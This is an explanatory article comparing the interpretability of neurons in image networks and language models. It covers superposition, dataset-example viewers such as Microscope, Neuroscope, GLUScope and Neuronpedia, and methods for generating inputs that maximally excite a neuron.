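# Are language model neurons harder to interpret than vision neurons? Dataset-example viewers, text editing and the evidence

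## What a neuron is, and where the question came from

An artificial neural network is a program made of layers of many simple numerical units, called neurons by loose analogy with the brain. Training on examples sets the strengths of the connections between them. For any input, each neuron outputs a number called its activation. Interpreting a neuron means stating which property of the input makes that number large. Researchers who tried this on networks that classify photographs found many neurons they could name, including some that respond to curves at a particular angle and others that respond to wheels or dogs' heads. Similar attempts on language models, the networks behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, were much less successful. It is hard to tell whether this reflects a real difference between the two kinds of network, partly because "neuron" means slightly different things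 in the two cases and "harder to interpret" can mean several things in either.

### Neurons in an image network

InceptionV1 is the image network whose individual neurons people have studied most closely. Google researchers trained it to classify images using ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. It is a convolutional network, so each layer applies the same set of small filters at every position in the image. At each position, a filter takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs in a small window, say five cells by five. An activation function then turns the sum into the filter's output. InceptionV1 uses ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero.

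*The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, an article in the online journal Distill, describes a layer's output as a three-dimensional block of numbers. Two dimensions give the position in the image and the third gives the filter. The outputs of one filter form a slice of the block called a channel. This slice is the channel's activation map, a coarse picture that is bright wherever the filter responded. If the filter detects wheels, its map for a photograph of a car from the side would have two bright patches near the bottom.

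People who interpret image networks usually count a whole channel as one neuron, with one activation at each image position, because the cells of a channel share their weights and so respond to the same thing in different places. Strictly, every cell of the block is a unit, and *Feature Visualization*, another Distill article, uses separate notation for a neuron at one position and for a whole channel.

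### Neurons in a language model

A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. "Stragglers", for example, might reach the model as "st", "rag" and "glers". The model uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for each possible next token.

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token, and each layer adds something to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, treated this running sum as a shared channel of communication, the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. A layer makes its additions in two steps. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens. The MLP block (for "multilayer perceptron") then works on each token's vector separately. If h is the stream as it enters a layer, Barez, Wu and colleagues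 (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the steps as

`h′ = h + Attn(h)`, and then `h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)`,

leaving out a rescaling operation called layer normalisation.

The neurons are inside the MLP block. The block first maps the stream vector to a longer hidden vector, then applies an activation function to each entry of that vector on its own, and finally maps the result back to the size of the stream. A neuron is one entry of the hidden vector, after the activation function. For a stream vector x at some token, that neuron adds to the stream

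`Act(w_in · x) w_out`.

Here w_in and w_out are vectors learned in training, and the dot product w_in · x measures how strongly x points along w_in. Many models also add a constant, the bias, before applying the activation function. The activation is the number Act(w_in · x). The neuron multiplies w_out by this number and adds the result to the stream, so it adds nothing when the activation is zero. The output of the whole block is the sum of these terms over all its neurons, plus any constant. The original transformer used ReLU. Later models such as GPT-2 used GELU, a smooth function similar to ReLU with a minimum of about −0.17.

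Because the block uses the same weights at every token, a language neuron produces one activation per token, much as an image neuron produces one per position. But attention has already mixed information from the preceding text into x, so a neuron can respond to a token in one context and ignore it in another. *Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) reports three neurons that fire on the token "die": one when the text is German, one when it is Dutch and one when it is Afrikaans. The models had an unusual activation function, designed to make neurons easier to interpret. Later text doesn't affect a token's activation, since models of this kind attend only backwards.

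Many recent models use a more complicated neuron. The Llama and OLMo models have gated units of a type called SwiGLU, and Google's Gemma models have a close variant. Gerstner and Schütze (2026), in *GLUScope*, give the contribution of one SwiGLU neuron as

`Swish(w_gate · x) (w_in · x) w_out`, where `Swish(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z))`.

The neuron now has two input vectors, and its activation is the product of Swish(w_gate · x) and w_in · x. Suppose w_gate · x is 3 and w_in · x is −4. Swish(3) is about 2.86, so the activation is about −11.4, and the neuron subtracts a large multiple of w_out. A ReLU neuron's activation is never negative, and a GELU neuron's can be only slightly negative. A gated neuron's activation can be strongly negative or strongly positive, and the signs of the two dot products can combine in four ways.

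These combinations can behave differently. Gerstner and Schütze examined a neuron in the last layer of OLMo-7B whose w_out points towards the token "again". In 67.7% of cases the gate input was positive and the other input negative, so the activation was negative. The strongest of these cases tended to come just before adverbs such as "meanwhile" or "instead". When both inputs were positive, they found no obvious pattern. The top example fell on "door" and the next on the end of "volcanoes". The neuron was readable when both inputs were negative, in about 17% of cases, where "again" was often the correct next token, as after "once". Collecting only the neuron's largest positive activations would have missed these cases.

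### Why look at single neurons at all

A network could in principle store a property of the input along any direction in a layer, meaning any weighted combination of its neurons. The main theoretical reason to start with single neurons is that something in the architecture makes the layer's individual axes, which are its neurons, special. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) calls this a privileged basis.

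There is no reason to expect any single coordinate of the residual stream, such as the 500th, to mean anything in particular. Every component that reads the stream first multiplies it by a matrix, and every component that writes to it ends with another matrix multiplication. If someone rotated all the stream vectors by the same fixed rotation and adjusted those matrices to compensate, each coordinate would hold a different number, but the model would give exactly the same output for every text, normalisation aside.

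The hidden layer of an MLP block cannot be rotated without changing the result, because the activation function acts on each entry separately. Suppose a layer has two neurons with inputs (1, −1). ReLU gives (1, 0). If we first rotate the inputs by 45 degrees, to about (1.41, 0), ReLU leaves them unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead. The activation function can act on a property alone if it lies along a single neuron's axis. If the property is spread over many neurons, the function acts on pieces of it, each mixed with whatever else those neurons carry. This creates some pressure during training to line properties up with neurons, though other pressures may outweigh it. The same reasoning applies to the channels of a convolutional network. Elhage and colleagues regard a privileged basis as the minimum condition for asking whether a neuron is interpretable, and usually reserve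 the word "neuron" for axes that meet it.

In real models, a few coordinates of the residual stream stand out, although in theory its axes are arbitrary. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, studied a model with 200 million parameters and 1,280 stream coordinates. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 of those coordinates sometimes took extreme values. If the axes were arbitrary, large values would be spread evenly across them. When the researchers rotated a version of the model, its prediction error barely changed, so the model did not need these special axes. They suspected that the axes came from Adam, the usual training algorithm, which rescales its updates one coordinate at a time. A later LessWrong post, *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer*, supports this explanation, since a 12-million-parameter model trained with a simpler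 algorithm had no such axes. The outlier coordinates do have a function, which *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models* (2025) finds is mainly to predict common tokens. But they are few, and they give no reason to go through the other coordinates one by one.

### Features, polysemantic neurons and superposition

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, whether or not any one neuron stands for it. Researchers have not made this definition much more exact. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions. If any function of the input counts, then "cat plus car" is as good a feature as "cat", which seems wrong. If only properties that people understand count, the definition leaves out properties such as a chemical regularity that a protein-folding network has learned but no chemist has discovered. They preferred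 a third definition, that a feature is a property a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron to, but admitted that it was slightly circular. Barez and colleagues add the causal condition that changing the feature inside the network should change the related behaviour.

The choice affects what we conclude from a neuron that nobody can interpret. The neuron may respond to a useful feature that people have not thought of. In InceptionV1, for example, a group of neurons responds to fine texture on one side and coarse texture on the other. Researchers found these neurons puzzling until they saw that such a contrast often marks the edge of an object against a blurred background.

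A monosemantic neuron responds to one nameable property, while a polysemantic neuron responds to several that seem unrelated. The standard example of a polysemantic neuron comes from *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020). Neuron 4e:55, in a late layer of InceptionV1, fires for cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. When researchers generated images to excite it, they got recognisable eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, which suggests that the neuron isn't responding to some subtle shape common to all three.

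A neuron can respond to varied inputs without being polysemantic. One that fires both for the sign outside a grocery shop and for the shelves inside has a single sensible description, and researchers call it multifaceted. A polysemantic neuron responds to unrelated inputs, though what counts as unrelated can depend on human judgement. Neuroscientists have found the same phenomenon, and *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) gives their name for it, "mixed selectivity". Polysemantic neurons make it harder to trace how a network computes something. Olah and colleagues point out that if a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible relations.

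The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, the hypothesis that a layer stores more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions, which works if few of the features are present at once. Olah and colleagues described what looks like a case of it in InceptionV1. One layer has a clean car detector, a neuron that responds to windows above wheels. The next layer instead spreads the car information over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. Since cars and dogs seldom appear together, later layers can still tell them apart. A layer with more features than neurons must have polysemantic neurons, but finding polysemantic neurons doesn't prove that a layer has more features than neurons. As *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) explains, a layer with exactly as many features as neurons could represent them along axes rotated away from the neurons, and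 each neuron would still respond to a mixture of features. Barez and colleagues accordingly still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis.

### From InceptionV1 to language models

*Zoom In*, published in March 2020 by a team mostly at OpenAI, argued against researchers who doubted that neurons meant much. After thousands of hours of studying neurons, the team believed that the typical neuron (or, in some cases, some other direction in a layer) was understandable. Their best example was a family of curve detectors in an early layer. Each detector responds to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels in one orientation, and together they cover all orientations. *Zoom In* gives seven kinds of evidence for this reading, including that setting a detector's weights by hand produces similar behaviour.

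Image networks are a less clean standard of comparison than the famous examples suggest. The same essay called polysemantic neurons a major challenge. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) later used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a larger set of features, and found curve detectors for orientations the known neurons didn't cover. It also found polysemantic neurons in the early layers, which people had thought were easy to interpret.

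The comparison with language models came in June 2022 from the AI company Anthropic, where Chris Olah, the first author of *Zoom In*, was by then working. In *Softmax Linear Units*, Elhage and colleagues wrote that polysemanticity had been seen in vision models before but "seems especially severe in standard transformer language models". Despite considerable effort, they had made very little progress on the first MLP layer of any standard model. They had heard of similar trouble from other researchers and noted that such failures are rarely published. The experience of these researchers is some evidence, but they did not rate an image network alongside their language models. They also could not tell how much differences in success came from the models, the methods, or what each group meant by "interpretable".

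### Three meanings of "harder"

The mildest version of the claim is that when people see the inputs that excite randomly chosen neurons, fewer language neurons than image neurons will suggest a meaning. To measure how often language neurons do, Elhage and colleagues gave a rater one or two minutes per neuron and asked whether a single rule covered at least 80% of the strongest firings. They expected hurried raters to sometimes accept a wrong rule and sometimes miss a correct one that takes longer to see. They thought the second mistake might be happening with their largest model, whose neurons seemed to represent more sophisticated ideas.

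A stronger claim is that interpretations of language neurons fail more often than those of vision neurons when tested. The curve detectors passed seven kinds of test, and very few neurons of any kind have been examined as thoroughly. A network could have many neurons that look clear at first but whose interpretations fail, or only a few that suggest a meaning but whose interpretations all hold up. In a note added after publication, Elhage and colleagues became more pessimistic about their quick ratings, because the strongest examples show only what a neuron does when it fires strongly, and the same neuron may respond weakly to many other things.

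Neurons may also explain less of a language model than of a vision model, even when every interpretation is correct. Someone who labelled the relevant neurons "dog" in the InceptionV1 layer after the car detector would be roughly right about each one but would miss the cars. If language models spread more of their features in this way, a complete list of neuron meanings would leave out more of what the model represents. Size adds to the problem, because GPT-3 has millions of neurons, and Elhage and colleagues doubted that describing every one would add up to an understanding of the whole model.

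Progress on one of these fronts can be a setback on another. *Softmax Linear Units* introduced an activation function that made more neurons readable at a glance. But it also reported signs that the model was carrying other features in small activations spread across many neurons, which would not show up in each neuron's strongest examples.

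## Collecting and displaying the inputs that excite a neuron

Researchers usually begin studying a neuron by running the network over a large collection of real images or texts and looking at the inputs that activated the neuron most. These inputs are called the neuron's dataset examples. If its top twenty photographs all contain wheels, a sensible first guess is that the neuron responds to wheels. Several groups have collected dataset examples for every neuron in a network and put them online, with a page for each neuron. Such a site is called a neuron viewer or dataset-example viewer. Their creators differ in how much material they searched and how much of it they show, and both choices affect what a neuron appears to represent.

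### From a corpus to a page

For a language model, the procedure starts with a corpus, a large body of text, cut into passages short enough for the model to read in one go. As the model reads a passage d of n tokens, each neuron produces n activations, one per token. The passage's score for that neuron is the highest of them:

`s(d) = max(a_1, a_2, …, a_n)`

For each neuron, the program keeps a running list of the k passages with the highest scores, where k is usually a few dozen at most. Suppose k is 3 and a neuron's list holds passages with scores of 8.1, 7.4 and 6.9. If the next passage peaks at 7.0 on its 212th token, the program replaces the passage that scored 6.9 with the new one and records the position of the peak.

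Running lists are necessary because the full record would be enormous. Llama-3-8B, Meta's eight-billion-parameter language model, has 458,752 neurons. On a corpus of 20 million tokens, which is small by current standards, they would produce about 9.2 trillion activations, or more than 18 terabytes at two bytes each.

After the run, the program extracts some text around each peak from the corpus. It colours each token according to the neuron's activation, so the reader can see where the neuron fired. Each neuron gets its own page, with an address made from the model's name, the layer and the neuron's number.

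The procedure for an image network is nearly the same. A photograph's score is the highest number in the channel's activation map, and the program can crop the photograph around the spot where that number occurs.

Because each passage gets only one score, a web page that repeats the same phrase fifty times can take only one place on the list, when it might otherwise fill it. Gerstner and Schütze apply this rule in their viewer, GLUScope, even when a text has several very high activations at different positions.

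### Microscope and the case for linkable neurons

The best-known viewer for image networks is *Microscope*, which OpenAI released in April 2020. It covered every significant layer and neuron of eight or nine image classifiers that researchers often study; OpenAI gave both numbers in its announcement. The classifiers included InceptionV1, AlexNet (which won the ImageNet competition in 2012) and a version of ResNet. The collection contained millions of images.

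A visitor chose a layer from a diagram of the network and then chose a display. InfoQ, a technology news site, listed three kinds. A feature visualisation is an artificial image optimised to excite the neuron. Dataset examples are photographs that made the neuron fire strongly. A tuning curve, a term from neuroscience, is a plot of the neuron's responses to a family of synthetic images. For a curve detector, the family might be drawings of the same curve at a series of angles, and the plot would peak at the angle that excites the neuron most.

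The tuning curve deserves more attention than it usually gets, because it includes inputs that don't excite the neuron. A page of top photographs can show that a neuron responds to curves at 45 degrees, but not much about how far a curve can rotate before the neuron stops responding. No widely used language viewer has an equivalent, partly because it is hard to define a change to a sentence that corresponds to rotating an image by ten degrees.

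OpenAI's main argument for building Microscope was speed. All the models and visualisation code were already public, so anyone could have made these images, but doing so was tedious. Looking up a neuron in Microscope took seconds, whereas generating its images had taken minutes. OpenAI credited this quick feedback with the discovery of unexpected neurons, including the texture-contrast neurons of InceptionV1. Visualising a whole network could also take hundreds of hours of GPU time, and sharing the images meant that others didn't have to repeat that work.

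The other argument was that a page for each neuron would help researchers check one another's work. OpenAI gave the example of a researcher who believes that neuron 4c:447 of InceptionV1 detects cars, and that the network builds it from a wheel detector, 4b:373, and a window detector, 4b:237. If the pages have permanent addresses, a sceptical colleague can look at all three neurons. The address also identifies the network, which matters because at least five versions of InceptionV1 were in circulation, and neuron 447 in one may not resemble neuron 447 in another.

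Others have since built similar sites. One re-creation for InceptionV1 shows an optimised image for each neuron and the ten ImageNet photographs that excited it most, each next to a crop of the region most responsible. The site presents these as evidence, not as definitive labels. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay by Cammarata from the interpretability company Goodfire, links to a browsable version of a modernised and retrained InceptionV1.

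### Neuroscope, the same idea for text

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, built Neuroscope, the closest language equivalent, in 2022. It covers 25 models. According to *DeepDecipher* (Garde, Kran and Barez, 2023), these include four sizes of GPT-2, three Pythia models and a range of small models that Nanda trained for research. Some of the small models use SoLU, the activation function from *Softmax Linear Units*, and others use GELU.

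Each Neuroscope page shows the 20 passages on which the neuron reached its highest activations. Garde and colleagues give the length of a passage as 1,024 tokens, and Gerstner and Schütze give it as 2,048, so each is at least several hundred words long. The corpus searched depends on the model's training data. For models trained on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, Neuroscope searched 9 billion tokens. For models trained on the Pile, a more varied collection that includes code and scientific papers, it searched 2 billion. For the remaining models, it searched 1.4 billion tokens of web text and 0.3 billion of Python code.

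Some neurons respond to very specific text. Neuron 456 in a one-layer SoLU model fires on the word "the" when it follows "love", in what appear to be the comment sections of arts-and-crafts blogs. A researcher would be unlikely to guess this in advance and write a test for it, which is a good reason to browse real examples before forming a theory.

Neuroscope has no feature visualisations or tuning curves. It shows only the passages that activate each neuron most strongly, so a reader cannot tell what the neuron does on ordinary text. Gerstner and Schütze, who developed their own viewer from it, also note that Neuroscope offers little besides these top activations and doesn't cover newer models.

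Readers also can't easily go from a topic to a neuron, because Neuroscope's pages are in numerical order. Garde and colleagues built DeepDecipher partly to solve this problem. It republishes Neuroscope's examples and adds a search box, which uses a method that replaces tokens in a neuron's top examples to find which tokens matter. In a six-layer SoLU model, a search for "hello" found seven neurons and a search for "hola" found none, as one might expect from a corpus filtered for English. A search for "Apple" found eight, of which five concerned the company, two concerned the fruit and one was unclear. Because the method starts from each neuron's strongest examples, the results would miss a neuron that responds moderately to "hola" but more strongly to something else.

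### Which text, and how much of it

The safest corpus is a sample of the text the model trained on, since training fitted the neurons to that text. Neuroscope uses such text where possible. Gerstner and Schütze chose OLMo-7B for GLUScope because its developers, unusually, had published its training corpus, Dolma. Meta did not release the training text of Llama-3-8B, so one public collection of examples for that model uses FineWeb-Edu, a set of web pages selected for their educational value. A substitute corpus can make a neuron look narrower than it is. If most of the fiction in a corpus is romance, a neuron that responds to all fiction will look like a romance neuron.

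A larger corpus gives rare features more chance to appear. Suppose a neuron responds most strongly to the name of a minor battle, which occurs about once in a million tokens. In 2 billion tokens, the name occurs about 2,000 times and can easily fill a list of the neuron's top 20 examples. In 20 million tokens, it occurs about 20 times, which is just enough. In 4 million, it occurs about four times, and weaker triggers fill the rest of the list.

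The Llama-3-8B collection is close to this last case, although it draws on a lot of text. It was built by running 4 million segments of 128 tokens through the model, 512 million tokens in all. To save memory, it compares activations at only one fixed position in each segment, around the 96th token. This gives 4 million activations per neuron, of which the collection keeps the top 32. The run took about 12 hours on a single A100, a data-centre GPU.

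GLUScope took about five days on the same kind of GPU for some 20 million tokens, though Gerstner and Schütze think better code could reduce this. It considers every position and tracks more about each neuron. The neurons of OLMo-7B are gated, so each has two inputs, whose signs can combine in four ways. GLUScope counts how often each combination occurs and keeps separate lists of 16 examples for each. Within each combination, it ranks examples separately by the final activation, the gate input, the other input and the output of the gate's activation function.

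The displayed examples also become more extreme as the corpus grows. When the list shows the top 20 of 9 billion tokens, only one token in 450 million appears.

| Viewer | Candidate tokens | Examples kept per neuron | Candidates per example kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuroscope, OpenWebText models | 9 billion | 20 | 450 million |
| Neuroscope, Pile models | 2 billion | 20 | 100 million |
| GLUScope | 20 million | 16 per sign combination | up to 1.25 million |
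| Llama-3-8B collection | 4 million | 32 | 125,000 |

Searching more text therefore makes the list more likely to contain what excites the neuron most, but also makes it less representative of what the neuron does on a typical page. Even a very large corpus can miss the strongest input. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, another study from Goodfire, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write texts that excited neurons more than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

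### How much context to show

Once the program has found a peak, someone must decide how much of the surrounding text to show. Short passages are much quicker to read, but they may leave out earlier text that the neuron depends on. For instance, a neuron that fires throughout Python code may look meaningless in a ten-token fragment containing only a variable name and some brackets.

The Llama-3-8B collection shows 64 tokens, with the peak in the middle. The model had also read 64 earlier tokens of the segment, which could have influenced the activation but don't appear on the page. GLUScope shows everything from the beginning of the text to two tokens after the peak, though Gerstner and Schütze plan to cut more so that the relevant part stands out. On Neuronpedia, a site with pages for neurons and other components of many models, one of the automatic explanation programs uses only 24 tokens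 around the peak.

Text after the peak cannot have affected the activation, but it shows which word came next, and many neurons help to predict that word. Cammarata describes a neuron for the Titanic that seemed to have several unrelated functions. Often it was detecting that "boat" was about to come next, and the analysis tool had missed this because it used only the preceding text. GLUScope's two extra tokens are usually enough to identify such a case.

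### Top examples or the whole range

OpenAI took a different approach to selecting examples. In 2023 it published *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, along with GPT-4's explanations of every neuron in GPT-2 and a website, the neuron viewer, for browsing them. The largest GPT-2 has 307,200 neurons. A later version of the viewer is part of Transformer Debugger, a set of tools that OpenAI released in 2024 for studying small language models. According to Gerstner and Schütze, the viewer shows examples from several bands of a neuron's activations, such as the top 0.1% and the bottom 50%. It also lists the tokens most closely associated with the neuron's input and output weights, and other seemingly related neurons.

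Grouping examples into bands by activation strength lets the reader check whether a pattern continues at weaker activations, which the top examples alone cannot show. If the strongest examples are all about the Titanic and those in the next band are about ships in general, "Titanic" is too narrow a label. If the examples in the next band have nothing to do with ships, the neuron may be polysemantic, or its weaker activations may be noise.

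The argument for showing examples near the top of a neuron's activation range is that strong activations affect the model's predictions most. Tigges and colleagues studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an Alibaba model that sends each token through only some of the MLP blocks in a layer. When they removed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in those blocks, the model's prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. They found that neurons have most of their influence when their activations are above the 97th percentile or, on the negative side, below the 3rd.

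This is a good reason to show both ends of a neuron's range, especially for gated neurons. It is a weaker argument for top-20 lists, because the top 3% of activations is about one token in 33, while Neuroscope's examples are roughly one in 100 million. Neuroscope would therefore leave out nearly all the activations that count as strong in this study. A viewer based on this study would sample examples from across the top and bottom 3%.

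Bands can be defined by percentiles or by fractions of the neuron's strongest activation. Suppose a neuron's maximum is 10 and only one token in 100,000 takes it above 5. The top 0.1% of its activations is 100 tokens in every 100,000, so 99 out of 100 examples from that band will be below half the maximum. A reader might conclude that the neuron's strong responses have no clear pattern, when almost none of the examples show a strong response. A band defined as "above 5" would show only the strong ones. Cammarata suspects that percentiles are more common because they are easier to think about, and is wary of imposing one standard on all neurons. Someone judging another person's interpretation would benefit from knowing which definition a phrase like "top activations" refers to.

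### Neuronpedia

Neuronpedia began in the summer of 2023 as a reference site for the neurons of GPT-2 Small. Its founder, the former Apple engineer Johnny Lin, added OpenAI's data and Neuroscope's examples to it and made it a game in which visitors wrote explanations for neurons. The site later focused on the features learned by sparse autoencoders, which many researchers had come to prefer to neurons. In February 2026, Gerstner and Schütze wrote that it was still not designed for exploring neurons directly.

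That changed in November 2026, when Neuronpedia announced pages for 8.6 million neurons from nine models. The whole site holds more than five terabytes of activations, explanations and other data. Its standard page shows a unit's top examples, how often the unit is active, and which next tokens it makes more likely. As in Microscope, every page has its own link, and users can collect pages into lists or embed them elsewhere.

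The page also has a box where users can type new text to see how the unit responds. *Announcing Neuronpedia*, the post that introduced the site as a platform for sparse autoencoders, explains that top examples can mislead, so researchers need a way to check what they think they have found. Neuroscope's readers had to open a separate program to do this. Having the test on the same page as the examples is probably the most important improvement over Neuroscope for ordinary use, since people will actually run a check that takes ten seconds.

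### How large a full viewer is

Llama-3-8B is a convenient model for estimating the size of a complete viewer. It has 32 layers with 14,336 neurons each, and its public collection keeps 32 snippets per neuron:

`32 × 14,336 × 32 = 14,680,064 snippets`

At 64 tokens each, the snippets contain about 940 million tokens. For each token, the viewer needs the token's identity and the neuron's activation, which is used for the colouring. If these take four bytes and two bytes respectively, the data comes to about 5.6 gigabytes, which fits on a phone.

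Other designs need more storage. Twenty passages of 1,024 tokens for each neuron, as in Neuroscope, would come to 9.4 billion tokens and about 56 gigabytes. GLUScope's 16 examples for each of four sign combinations would come to 29.4 million, or 117 million with separate rankings for all four quantities it records. The method that needs the least storage is to save only each peak's position in the corpus and fetch the text on request. At eight bytes per position, the list for all 14.7 million snippets would take less than 120 megabytes, but the viewer would have to recompute the activations for each page.

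Storage is thus a small problem for one model of this size, but a larger one for a site with dozens of models and several sets of learned features for each. *Announcing Neuronpedia* mentions difficulties in producing and storing such pages even for GPT-2 Small. Producing them can also be slow. GLUScope takes 30 to 60 seconds per page after the main run, and at 30 seconds a single machine would need 159 days to cover as many neurons as Llama-3-8B has. Gerstner and Schütze publish pages for only a few selected neurons and let users generate others, reasoning that no one could look at all of them.

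The raters for *Softmax Linear Units* spent at most two minutes on each neuron. At that rate, one person would need about 15,300 hours, or more than seven years of full-time work, to go through every neuron in Llama-3-8B.

### Reading a page of images and a page of text

A reader also learns much less in two minutes from a page of text examples than from a page of images. They can look at ten photographs together and notice almost at once if all ten contain a dog's head, but they have to read text one passage at a time. Twenty passages of 1,024 tokens contain roughly 15,000 words, which take about an hour to read. Even the 32 short snippets in the Llama-3-8B collection contain about 1,500 words and take around six minutes.

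Readers cope by looking first at the brightest token in each passage. This works well for the many neurons in the lower layers of Llama-3-8B that respond to a single word or part of a word, because the same word highlighted 32 times is as easy to spot as a row of wheels. But the higher layers contain neurons like one in layer 15 that responds to the idea of something being removed to relieve a bad situation. The brightest tokens on its page may have nothing visible in common, so the reader must understand what is happening in each passage.

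The colour can also mislead, because it marks the token where the neuron fired and the cause may be earlier in the text. For the neuron that fires on "the" after "love", the colour falls on "the", the most common word in English. Readers can see "love" next to it, but they need the rest of the text to tell that these are craft blogs. Crops from photographs have a similar weakness in the late layers of an image network, where a neuron can draw on most of the picture, but there readers can still see the rest of the picture.

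Tokenisation is a smaller obstacle. Some apostrophes and quotation marks in OpenWebText become two tokens, neither of which is a readable character. A viewer that prints one token at a time shows a gap or a pair of odd symbols in the middle of a name.

These differences could explain some of the reported gap between vision and language neurons. A rater who spends two minutes on each page will see nearly all of the images but may only skim the text, and so is more likely to label a clear but abstract language neuron "no pattern". A fair comparison would need to account for reading time, for instance by letting raters continue until they are satisfied and recording how long they took.

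## Generating an ideal input: easy for images, hard for text

Real photographs and texts rarely contain only one property. If every photograph that excites a neuron shows white clouds in a blue sky, the neuron might be responding to clouds, to blue, or to anything soft and white. Feature visualisation gets round this problem by constructing an input from scratch to excite the neuron as much as possible, so everything in it should be there because it raises the activation. Researchers have done this with image networks for years, but equivalent methods for language models began to work reasonably well only in 2024.

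### Growing an image from noise

The program starts with an image x made of random noise. It then calculates, for every pixel, how much the neuron's activation a would change if that pixel became slightly brighter or darker. Together these numbers form the gradient, ∇a(x). The program changes all the pixels a little in the direction that raises the activation, and repeats this many times:

`x ← x + η ∇a(x)`

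Here η is a small number that sets the step size. To visualise a whole channel, the program uses the channel's average activation over all positions.

On its own, this procedure produces images full of fine, meaningless patterns that strongly excite the neuron but never occur in photographs. *Feature Visualization* relates these patterns to adversarial examples, which are images altered almost imperceptibly to fool a network. The patterns seem to come partly from layers that skip positions or pool neighbouring ones, because these layers create checkerboard patterns in the gradient.

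A simple and effective remedy is to shift, rotate or rescale the image at random before each step. Moving the image slightly disrupts patterns that depend on exact pixel positions but leaves a wheel recognisable. The program can also blur the image or penalise differences between neighbouring pixels, although this weakens real edges along with the noise. Another technique adjusts the image's spatial frequencies instead of its individual pixels, and scales them so that fine detail does not dominate.

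Stronger constraints make the result look more like a photograph. For instance, the program can search only among images that a separate generative model can produce, but then it is hard to tell which details came from the neuron and which from the generative model. *VITAL* (2025) starts from noise and adjusts the image until its features in several layers are distributed like those of real reference photographs.

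Even a clean image may show only part of what a neuron responds to. For one InceptionV1 neuron, the optimised image looked like the top of a dog's head, with both eyes. The researchers then generated several images together, using an objective that favoured differences between them. Some of the new images had no eyes, but they shared the texture of fur. Dataset examples supported this reading, including a spoon with a texture and colour similar to dog fur.

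### Why small steps do not work for words

A green pixel can turn red gradually, but nothing meaningful lies between the words "green" and "red" (Bäuerle and Wexler, 2020, *What does BERT dream of?*). Language models do convert each token into a vector, called its embedding, which a program can change in small steps. But the embeddings of real tokens are isolated points in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. The optimised vector may be far from all of them, and replacing it with the nearest token can lose most of the neuron's activation.

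One attempted solution, the Gumbel-softmax method, lets the program begin with mixtures of tokens and gradually forces it to choose one. Each token in the vocabulary has a score, and the input at a given position is a weighted average of all the embeddings, with weights

`softmax(scores / t)`

The temperature t controls how evenly the weights are spread. If three tokens have scores of 2, 1 and 0, a temperature of 1 gives them weights of about 67%, 24% and 9%. At a temperature of 0.2, the top token gets more than 99%. The program adjusts the scores using gradients while it lowers the temperature, and ends with something close to a real token at each position.

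Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP*, used this method to find short phrases that excited neurons more than those found by simply searching a corpus. Bäuerle and Wexler then tried it on BERT, a larger language model released by Google in 2018. They started the program from one of the ten corpus sentences that excited the neuron most, but it often failed to match even that sentence's activation, especially when it could change every word. In one successful run, the activation rose from 0.0436 to 0.0570, but the sentence became gibberish.

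Bäuerle and Wexler found two likely causes. In one sentence, the best word for a particular position was "hands", but the program had given it a very low weight early on. As the temperature fell, the program could no longer return to "hands" and had to choose among three word fragments that barely activated the neuron. Another neuron responded strongly to "for" but much less to the tokens with the most similar embeddings, so the gradient did little to guide the search toward "for". The method worked better when they used it to recover a sentence from the activations of a whole layer, which provide much more information than one neuron does. It did this best for early layers.

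*Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization* (2023) found that individual BERT neurons do not represent clear-cut units such as words. If so, the best embedding for a neuron may not be close to any single word, and no rounding method would fix that.

### Searching over real tokens

Later methods use the gradient only to suggest replacements, and then test those replacements on the model. Suppose the token at some position has embedding e. Replacing it with a token whose embedding is e′ should change the activation by roughly

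`(e′ − e) · ∇a`

where ∇a is the gradient with respect to that position's embedding. This estimate is cheap to compute for the whole vocabulary but often wrong, because a change of word is not a small step. The program therefore picks some promising replacements, runs the model on each resulting text and keeps the best. This method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), was originally a way to find prompts that defeat a chatbot's safety training. Its output is usually a jumble of word fragments and punctuation.

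Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, adapted it to produce more natural text. Their algorithm, Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO), looks for a text t that maximises

`a(t) − λ × CE(t)`

The cross-entropy CE(t) is low when a language model assigns each token a high probability given the ones before it. A larger λ therefore favours more natural text over a higher activation. Because the best balance differs between neurons, EPO uses eight values of λ at once and keeps the best text for each. On Pythia-12B, an open language model with 12 billion parameters, the researchers used texts of 12 tokens and tested 256 candidates in each of 300 rounds. A run took about 200 seconds on one GPU.

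Their clearest result was for neuron 5 in layer 10, which responds to phrases that introduce examples. EPO found "for example", "i.e." and the Spanish "ejemplo", along with misspellings such as "exmaple". It also found combinations that strongly activate the neuron, such as "ie example, if", few of which would turn up in a corpus. At about equal naturalness, the generated texts reached activations 1 to 1.5 units higher than the best from 500 million tokens of real text. Many unrelated texts also produce activations of up to 5, so the neuron is not purely an "example" neuron.

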